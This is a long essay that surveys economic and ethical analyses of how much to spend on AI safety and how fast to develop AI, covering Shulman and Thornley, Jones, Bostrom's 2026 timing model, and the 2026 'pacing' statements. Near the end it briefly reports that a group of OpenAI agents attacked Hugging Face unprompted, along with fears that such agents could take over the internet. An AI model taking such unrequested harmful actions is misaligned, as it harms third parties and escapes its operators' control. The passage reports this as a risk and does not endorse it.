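- AI progress slows down for ten years and the danger no longer looks close. People who came because it was close move on to whatever interests them, when they could have taken up the next most important work for the long-term future.

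The third example looks less likely now than it did in 2022, since most forecasts of advanced AI have moved closer. But it shows that the living-people case depends, at any date, on inputs that can change within a few years, including the chance of catastrophe, how many people alive today would still be alive when it happened, what a billion dollars achieves, and the price of saving a life some other way. A donor who relies on this case has to recheck the calculation whenever they change. Someone who expects a very long future can ignore most such changes, but she depends on other assumptions, such as that the danger will eventually pass.

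Nanda had conceded a version of this objection before MacAskill made it. He wrote that a movement built around AI and pandemics might miss the next important cause, just as an early effective altruism movement built only around poverty might never have taken up longtermism. He accepted that risk because he thought both dangers were large and neglected.

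## 2023 to 2025: government cost-benefit analysis without the far future

A government that funds AI safety faces an easier test than a donor, who has to ask whether the same money would save more strangers from malaria. The government usually has to ask whether the protection is worth its price to taxpayers, since each of them gets the protection that everyone's taxes buy.

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) apply government cost-benefit analysis to the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes "even if future generations do not matter at all". Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They posted a draft online in March 2023, and the final version appeared in September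 2025 in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues.

### The price of a safer decade

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade.

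The AI figure may be too high for a calculation that counts deaths, because Ord's 10% also covers futures in which AI takes control and leaves people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat the full 10% as mass death.

They then list things the US government could pay for, such as prototype vaccines, better laboratory safety, arms-control work and AI safety research. These would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume this spending would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. To support this, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar but have no measurement to support it.

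Each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people. With 330 million Americans, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.

To compare lives with dollars, US agencies use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, $7 million. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. They discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to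 use. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion.

The programme costs each American about $1,200 and lowers their chance of dying by about one in 1,800. Thornley calculates that about 80% of the American years of life saved by preventing a 2035 catastrophe would belong to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to people born later are excluded.

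Shulman and Thornley think their assumptions are too cautious. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that estimate, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

Ord, who commented at length on the draft, doubted that the case was strong enough. The UK has about a fifth as many people as the US, and its government values a life at about a fifth of the American figure. The programme would therefore be worth about 25 times less to Britain, and would only about break even there on the most favourable assumptions. He also pointed out that a cost-benefit test applies to each part of a programme, so if the whole package is worth only 1.6 times its cost, its weaker parts probably fail. Shulman and Thornley replied that each part would probably pass on realistic assumptions,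 and that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that cost-sharing agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain.

### AI's share of the programme

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this calculation but only about 3% of the spending. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. Almost 94% of the money goes to biological threats, including $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in rivers and sewage.

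Since cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. If only Americans alive today count, the break-even cut is about 0.0019 points. Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk, spread evenly over the century, is about 1.05% per decade, so the AI work has to remove only about 0.15% of the risk in a decade to break even. If $10 billion removed 1% of that decade's risk, the benefit would be about $68 billion.

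Meeting this standard is far easier than matching the cost-effectiveness of bednets. One commenter on the draft accepted the case for government spending but said it left open whether an individual donor who cares only about the present generation should fund catastrophe prevention rather than GiveWell's charities.

Shulman and Thornley estimate only the effect of the whole package, so it is unclear whether AI work reaches the break-even figure. Another commenter thought the 0.1-point estimate was the weakest step and worried that a government might accept the package but drop the AI research, even if that research accounted for most of the reduction in risk.

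The pandemic work has a second justification that, unlike the case for the AI work, doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has seen roughly one pandemic that bad per century. If the government could lower the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, that alone would justify spending $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost.

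### Discounting and the date of the catastrophe

AI timelines affect the calculation through the discount factor, 1/(1 + *d*)^*T*, where *d* is the yearly discount rate and *T* is the number of years until the benefit arrives. Analysts discount partly because money not spent today could earn a return and buy more later, and partly because people generally prefer to have good things sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office asks for analyses at 3% and 7%, while the Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%.

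The table applies their method to other dates. The last two columns use the 7% rate and keep their other assumptions.

| Years until the catastrophe | Factor at 2% | Factor at 3% | Factor at 7% | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut at which $10 billion breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 | $906 billion | 0.0011 points |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 | $646 billion | 0.0015 points |
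| 20 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.26 | $328 billion | 0.003 points |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | $167 billion | 0.006 points |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.03 | $43 billion | 0.023 points |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.001 | $1.5 billion | 0.68 points |

At a 7% discount rate, the $400 billion programme is worth its cost only if the catastrophe it prevents is less than about 17 years away. The limit is about 39 years at 3% and about 58 years at 2%. So if AI were the only danger, someone who expects the catastrophe in the 2030s could support the programme at any of these rates. Someone who expects it around 2060, soon after the expert panel's central date for AGI, would have to reject it at 7%.

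The smaller AI budget remains justified even if the catastrophe is much further away, though how far depends on how effective the work is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, all of it falling in a single year, and $10 billion removes a hundredth of that risk. At a 7% discount rate, the money is well spent if that year is less than about 72 years away. The limit drops to about 38 years if the $10 billion removes only a thousandth of the risk, and to under four years if it removes a ten-thousandth.

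Short timelines also help by moving risk into the decade the programme covers. If Ord's 10% all falls within the next ten years, the same proportional cut is worth almost ten times as much as if the risk were spread over the century. Shulman and Thornley noted in a footnote that the most dangerous years for AI might be more than a decade off, which would make their figure for the current decade too high. The forecasts of late 2026 make that less of a worry.

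Some preparation for a distant danger is still worthwhile, but discounting usually favours doing it later. If the catastrophe is 50 years away and money earns 7% a year, a government that invests $1 billion now will have almost $30 billion to spend in 2076. The case for waiting assumes that money can buy the same safety later, which may be false for research that takes decades.

At these rates, standard cost-benefit analysis gives little weight to the far future. If a benefit is the same size every year forever, 99.9% of its discounted value falls within the first hundred years at 7%, and about 86% does even at 2%. A longtermist who counts a death in 2126 as heavily as a death in 2026 would reject the method, because at 7% one death now outweighs more than 800 deaths a century later. She can still accept its conclusions about AI if the danger is near, because discounting then makes little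 difference.

### Why they think the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist argument would also imply that governments should spend more on AI safety. They object that the best-known version, which rests on the enormous number of good lives the future may contain, would imply that governments should spend almost without limit.

On the restricted estimate of 100 trillion expected future lives, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves, in expectation, 100,000 future lives and about eight people now alive. At $7 million a life, a government that counted the future lives would be willing to spend about $700 billion on the policy.

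In Shulman and Thornley's examples, the government might then pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a tiny existential risk. It could also build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the world, whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. It would fund all this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going.

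They also argue that longtermists would lose little by relying on the cost-benefit test. The best ways of reducing existential risk, such as AI safety work, already pass it. Measures that fail it are less effective, and they achieve even less once the better ones are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second removes only another 0.25.

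The numbers in that example are invented, and it is unclear how far the example applies to AI. If safety research and government regulation make each other more effective, adding the second could achieve more than it would alone. The claim that much easy work remained also relied on a figure of less than $100 million a year for spending on AI risk. Philanthropic spending alone was probably well above $1 billion in 2026, more than the yearly average of their $10 billion budget.

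Ord disagreed with the overshoot argument, saying that many moral views besides longtermism treat extinction as especially bad. Someone might feel bound to the 10,000 generations before her and see this as a strong reason not to be part of the last one, but she has no reason to bankrupt the living for a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk. Even someone who cares equally about people at all times can believe there are limits to the sacrifices a government may impose, just as someone who cares equally about people in all countries can. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting its future.

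Shulman and Thornley answered that such views do not settle how much a government should spend. A minister who believes that extinction is especially bad still has to decide how much the risk must fall to justify another billion dollars. She can calculate that threshold with cost-benefit analysis, but she still has to estimate how much the spending would reduce the risk.

Commenters also disliked the phrase "democratically unacceptable". One said that voters today would not accept closing factory farms, but that it would be absurd to call campaigning to close them immoral. Ord added that people admire political leaders who persuade the public of something new, as the campaigners against slavery did. Shulman and Thornley replied that they object to governments imposing heavy burdens on people who have not been persuaded, not to campaigning.

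Ord also worried that cost-benefit analysis may sway civil servants but rarely moves voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. Shulman and Thornley said they were proposing a rule for which measures to fund, and that campaigners could use longtermist arguments to get those measures funded. This greatly narrows the disagreement, because a politician could speak about future generations in public and still ask her officials to apply the ordinary cost-benefit test to the budget.

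### Refuges

Some projects fail an ordinary cost-benefit test however well they work. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects of this kind, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a well-supplied shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge for 1,000 people would save at most 1,000 lives, but if its occupants were the only survivors, it might also allow all later generations to exist.

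Shulman and Thornley want governments to build refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral conviction. They call this altruistic willingness to pay and cite American precedents for counting it. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on disabled access to public buildings, it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to people who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think that would build extensive refuges.

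Longtermists can raise that amount by persuading people. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought that human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Respondents didn't have to spend any money, so their answers are weak evidence that people would pay.

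Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to treat the resulting budget as a ceiling, even when they lobby in private. They think longtermists owe this to their fellow citizens, and that people will shut the movement out of politics if they fear it is willing to sacrifice them. Longtermists give up least by accepting the ceiling when the danger is near, because people alive today then have their own reasons to pay for most of the work. But a refuge would do little for people alive today, whenever the catastrophe came.

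### Jones's spending model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, reached much larger sums by a different method. Jones started from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response, through reduced economic activity. Many experts think that AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade or two. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

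In his model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period, usually ten years, everyone either dies or goes on living. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u(c) is the well-being she gets from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after the spending, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts that value at about 1% a year. More spending lowers the risk but leaves her less to consume in the meantime. The main version of the model gives no weight to future generations.

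Jones assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values the average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. On these assumptions, optimal safety spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Share of GDP to spend each year |
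|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Extinction would come in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Extinction would come in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present population, also counts | 29.5% |

A later catastrophe date reduces the value of prevention less in Jones's calculation than in Shulman and Thornley's at 7%. Jones uses a low discount rate but also allows for ageing, since someone with 40 years left to live will have only 20 left if the catastrophe comes in 20 years. Together, discounting and ageing reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe 20 years away to about 41% of the full amount, compared with 26% at a 7% discount rate. A later date also gives people more years in which to spend. At 10.2% of GDP a year for 20 years, they would spend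 about two years' GDP in total, compared with less than one year's GDP if they had only five years.

These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000, or 1.6 years of GDP per head. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count the safety benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%, and 15.8% is the right share for a risk of 10%, not 1%. Some AI researchers do put the risk that high, so large sums could still be justified, but only if the risk is high.

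Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the risk between 0% and 2%, along with the other assumptions. On average, they justified spending 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of them justified spending at least 1%. A third justified spending nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The simulations use the same equation, so the average is probably too high as well. The abstract of the Jones chapter published by the University of Chicago Press repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases.

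One per cent of US GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's AI budget averages $1 billion. The difference is so large partly because they add up the cost of projects that somebody could start now, whereas Jones asks how much would be worth spending if more money always bought more safety. Nobody has described how a government would spend $280 billion a year on AI safety.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what share of its consumption society would give up every year, forever, to make advanced AI safe. They find that it should be willing to give up at least 10%, even on risk estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for doubting the danger. But they assume the payment makes AI completely safe, so their figure is the least that perfect safety would be worth, and readers can infer little from it about the return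 on an ordinary research grant.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised several of these problems in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* The risk from AI is more speculative than the risk from Covid-19, which was plainly killing people. It is also less clear what spending to reduce it would pay for, whereas everyone could see what people gave up by staying at home. Lashkari also showed how much the recommended spending depends on its assumed effect. Jones at one point suggests, as a cautious guess, that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its value. That guess implies that each person should pay about $1,000, while the main version of the model implies nearly $14,000.

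Lashkari also doubted whether anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. A rule that requires a company to test a model for six months before releasing it costs little public money. Its main drawback is that people wait six months longer for whatever good the model would do, and some may be too ill to wait that long.

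## 2022 to 2026: how fast to build AI if only living people count

If safe AI would cure diseases, more people will die of those diseases the longer it is delayed. Someone who cares about everyone alive today and someone who also cares about future generations can agree that safety research deserves money. Their reasons differ most on the pace of AI development, so they may still disagree about how long to wait for the results of that research.

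This is why MacAskill warned in 2022, in a comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, that people who come to AI only out of fear may end up wanting to speed it up. He wrote that well-behaved AI could offer them "a digital immortality of bliss", and that this outlook was already common in Silicon Valley.

The reasoning predates his warning. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that someone who counts only people who exist or will exist anyway has to weigh the danger that those people die of old age before the technology arrives against the danger that they die in a catastrophe it causes. He argued that such a person should put some emphasis on speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the same point.

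### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. If safe AI prevented all those deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. For someone who counts only living people, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save 83 million lives in expectation, more than the 62 million lost to the delay. Lowering it only to 9.5% would save about 41 million, fewer than the delay would lose.

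The assumption strongly favours building AI quickly. It requires AI to end ageing, accidents and murder for everyone, yet malaria still kills large numbers of people although bednets are cheap. Assuming that the cures arrive on the first day matters less than it seems to, because if they took ten years to develop and distribute, delaying AI by a year would still delay them by a year.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the slightly weaker assumption that medicine developed by superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The average person would then live for roughly another 1,400 years. The table shows how the required cut in risk changes with the benefit of safe AI. The last three rows compare years of life instead of deaths and assume that the average person has 40 years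 left without AI.

| What safe AI does for people alive today | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Prevents every death | 0.75 points |
| Gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 0.68 points |
| Has a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise changes nothing | 0.6 points |
| Adds 20 years to every life | 0.25 points |
| Has a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise changes nothing | 0.2 points |

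A case for speed remains even if AI is unlikely to greatly lengthen lives. If the chance is 10%, the required cut is still most of the original 0.75 points, because 1,400 years is so much longer than an ordinary life. Longtermist arguments that rest on a small chance of an enormous benefit raise a similar worry, but here the people who would benefit are already alive.

The table leaves out one advantage of waiting. If the AI is going to kill everyone, a one-year delay gives everyone another year of life first. At a 10% risk, that adds 830 million years of life in expectation. If safe AI would add 20 years to every life, the delay loses about 1.1 billion years, so the extra year offsets about three-quarters of the loss. Cutting the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points would then be enough to justify waiting.

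Someone who opposes a delay may not expect people to live much longer than they do now. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If safe AI cured cancer and did nothing else, each year of delay would still have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost to cancer. A ten-year delay would need a cut of 1.2 points. The required cuts are smaller if we count years of life lost instead of deaths, because people who die of cancer are older than average.

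The interests of living people also differ by age. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the coming year, so if she cares only about her own survival, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it cuts the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying in that year, so on the same assumption the delay has to cut the risk by about five points, though he may have grandchildren whose interests are closer to the 25-year-old's.

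### The same year on the total view

Bostrom's 2003 paper begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. His most cautious estimate is more than ten trillion for every second of delay. Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible might therefore want technology to advance as fast as possible.

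Bostrom concludes the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing all of it. In Bostrom's words, "a single percentage point of reduction of existential risks" would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The calculation that counts only living people requires a cut 7.5 million times as large.

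That ratio exaggerates the practical disagreement, because humanity could die out from some other cause while it waited. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background danger against the danger of deploying AI. Ord's estimates leave roughly a 7% chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.07% a year. If safe AI would remove all of that danger, a longtermist should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.07 percentage points. That is around a tenth of the cut that someone who counts only living people requires, not a ten-millionth. The ratio is in the millions only if waiting is otherwise safe.

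Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also points out that selfish actors should accept larger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a company might be willing to launch at a 15% risk of extinction but not at 30%. If a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, the company launches, and everyone faces a risk they would not have faced without the technique.

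### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom compares developing AI to operating on a heart patient who will soon die without surgery and might die during it, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient has to consider how long she would live without the operation and whether a better surgeon will be available if she waits. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract in February 2026 under the title *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

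Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

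The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. If AI is launched after *t* years, the expected number of years a living person has left is

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁.

The first part counts the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and p(t) is the risk that the launch kills everyone, which falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the best waiting times for many combinations, including these:

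| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if the risk hardly falls, and soon becomes unnecessary if the risk falls very fast. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

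One of the model's inputs makes waiting look much deadlier than it is. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, because a constant rate has to be that high for people to have 40 years left on average. But deaths are concentrated in old age, and only 0.75% of people die each year. At Bostrom's rate, 22% of the people alive today would die within ten years. The United Nations projects that about 8% will, and that the share won't reach 22% for 25 years.

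The next table repeats his calculation with the actual rate, for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column gives the waiting time on the total view, assuming the only downside of waiting is the 0.07% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe.

| Risk now | Living people, 2.5% die each year | Living people, 0.75% die each year | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 18 years |
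| 10% | launch now | 5 years | 25 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | 19% | 6% | 0.7% |

The waits in the third column are a little too long, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. But correcting the death rate still lengthens the wait from eight months to about ten years when the starting risk is 20%. If the risk is 10% or more, as many researchers accept, counting only living people supports a slowdown of several years, provided safety research makes steady progress. It still justifies launching at a risk about eight times as high as the total view does.

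Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year, which shrinks the benefits of a very long life and favors waiting. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If he also assumes that life after the launch will be twice as good, launching now is best again. His third change is to assume that people value additional years less as their lives get longer, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With all three changes, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and then launch a system with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

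In his most detailed version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, at 25% for another year, and more slowly afterwards. The best pause after AGI arrives is nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it is often best to hurry through the early years and pause near the end, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

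He says that none of this is a policy recommendation, partly because a real pause might go wrong. People might pause too early, decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The work might move to armies or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A short pause might become permanent.

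Bostrom's conclusions would change if medicine slowed ageing before superintelligence arrived. Fewer people would then die while waiting, and someone who didn't discount the future much could accept a far longer delay. He thinks this could happen if AGI is decades away, but he doubts that the systems just before AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. He thinks those systems are more likely to raise death rates, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

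### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He wrote in *Full speed ahead* that he was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65. He objects even though Bostrom's argument implies that people his age have more to gain from speed than younger people do. The accelerationist label fits Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI better than his advice about the months after it.

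Another critic, Jan Kulveit, objected to Bostrom's standard in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He pointed out that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He added that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, who need the technology sooner. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis.

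Another commenter thought that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If people should risk almost anything to make the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, he reasoned, then they should obviously take the risk. He said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is content. As evidence that governments do care about people not yet born, he cited plans for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on benefits for people now alive than on nuclear waste. He added that he would endorse the person-affecting view only as part of a more plausible mixture, not as the whole truth.

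Someone who holds such a mixture could give both calculations some weight. But averaging the waiting times would be a mistake, because a wrong launch date isn't equally bad on both views. Launching 20 years too early loses several percentage points of an immense future on the total view, while on the living-people view, a large share of the people who count would die if the launch came 20 years too late. How to compare those losses is an unsolved problem in acting under moral uncertainty.

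Several people said that Bostrom had left out the worst outcomes. If a few powerful people aligned AI to themselves, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97% to just under 49%, and it would fall further if those years were even worse.

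Bostrom's measure of risk also allows some disturbing trades. In a footnote, he says the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the first test, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. His later models partly address this by giving less value to each additional year of life.

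Some commenters also asked why AI should be the only way to avoid dying. One proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Another complained that Bostrom modelled many rates of safety progress but treated progress in biotechnology as a side case. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

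### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They say the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

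*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported the statement as a call to slow AI development. But Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a podcast interview that Gold quotes, saying companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels". Anthropic likewise spoke of letting society prepare.

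None of these reasons depends on people who will live after 2126. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that countries and companies must coordinate "to survive", which matters to people alive now. The stated reasons are only weak evidence of what motivates the signatories, because, as Mowshowitz notes, the wording avoids spelling out the full danger so that people could sign without agreeing about it. The signatories also disagree about the remedy. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

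Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories. In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

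If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants them to do with the time, including research on what happens inside AI models and more testing. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Bostrom similarly thinks a pause is most useful when researchers already have something close to the final system.

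Amodei also considers what people would lose if AI development slowed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is, so the two sums can show under what conditions his proposal would be worthwhile, but not whether it is.

If safe AI would prevent all deaths, about 1.5% of the people now alive would die because of a two-year delay. Suppose the delay also halves the risk of extinction. Someone who counts only living people should then support it if the initial risk is above 3%. At 10%, the delay lowers the risk by five percentage points, more than three times the 1.5% who would die because of it. At 2%, it lowers the risk by only one point, so that person should prefer to go ahead without the delay.

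On the total view, the same slowdown is worthwhile if the starting risk is above 0.3%, because two years of exposure to other existential risks adds about 0.15 percentage points of risk. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, reducing the risk by two ten-millionths of a percentage point would be enough to justify a two-year delay. The two views therefore lead to different conclusions about Amodei's proposal only if the starting risk is between about 0.3% and 3%. Most AI researchers' estimates are higher than that, though many include outcomes that would not kill everyone.

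People disagree more about whether to slow down for much longer. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can keep the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it.

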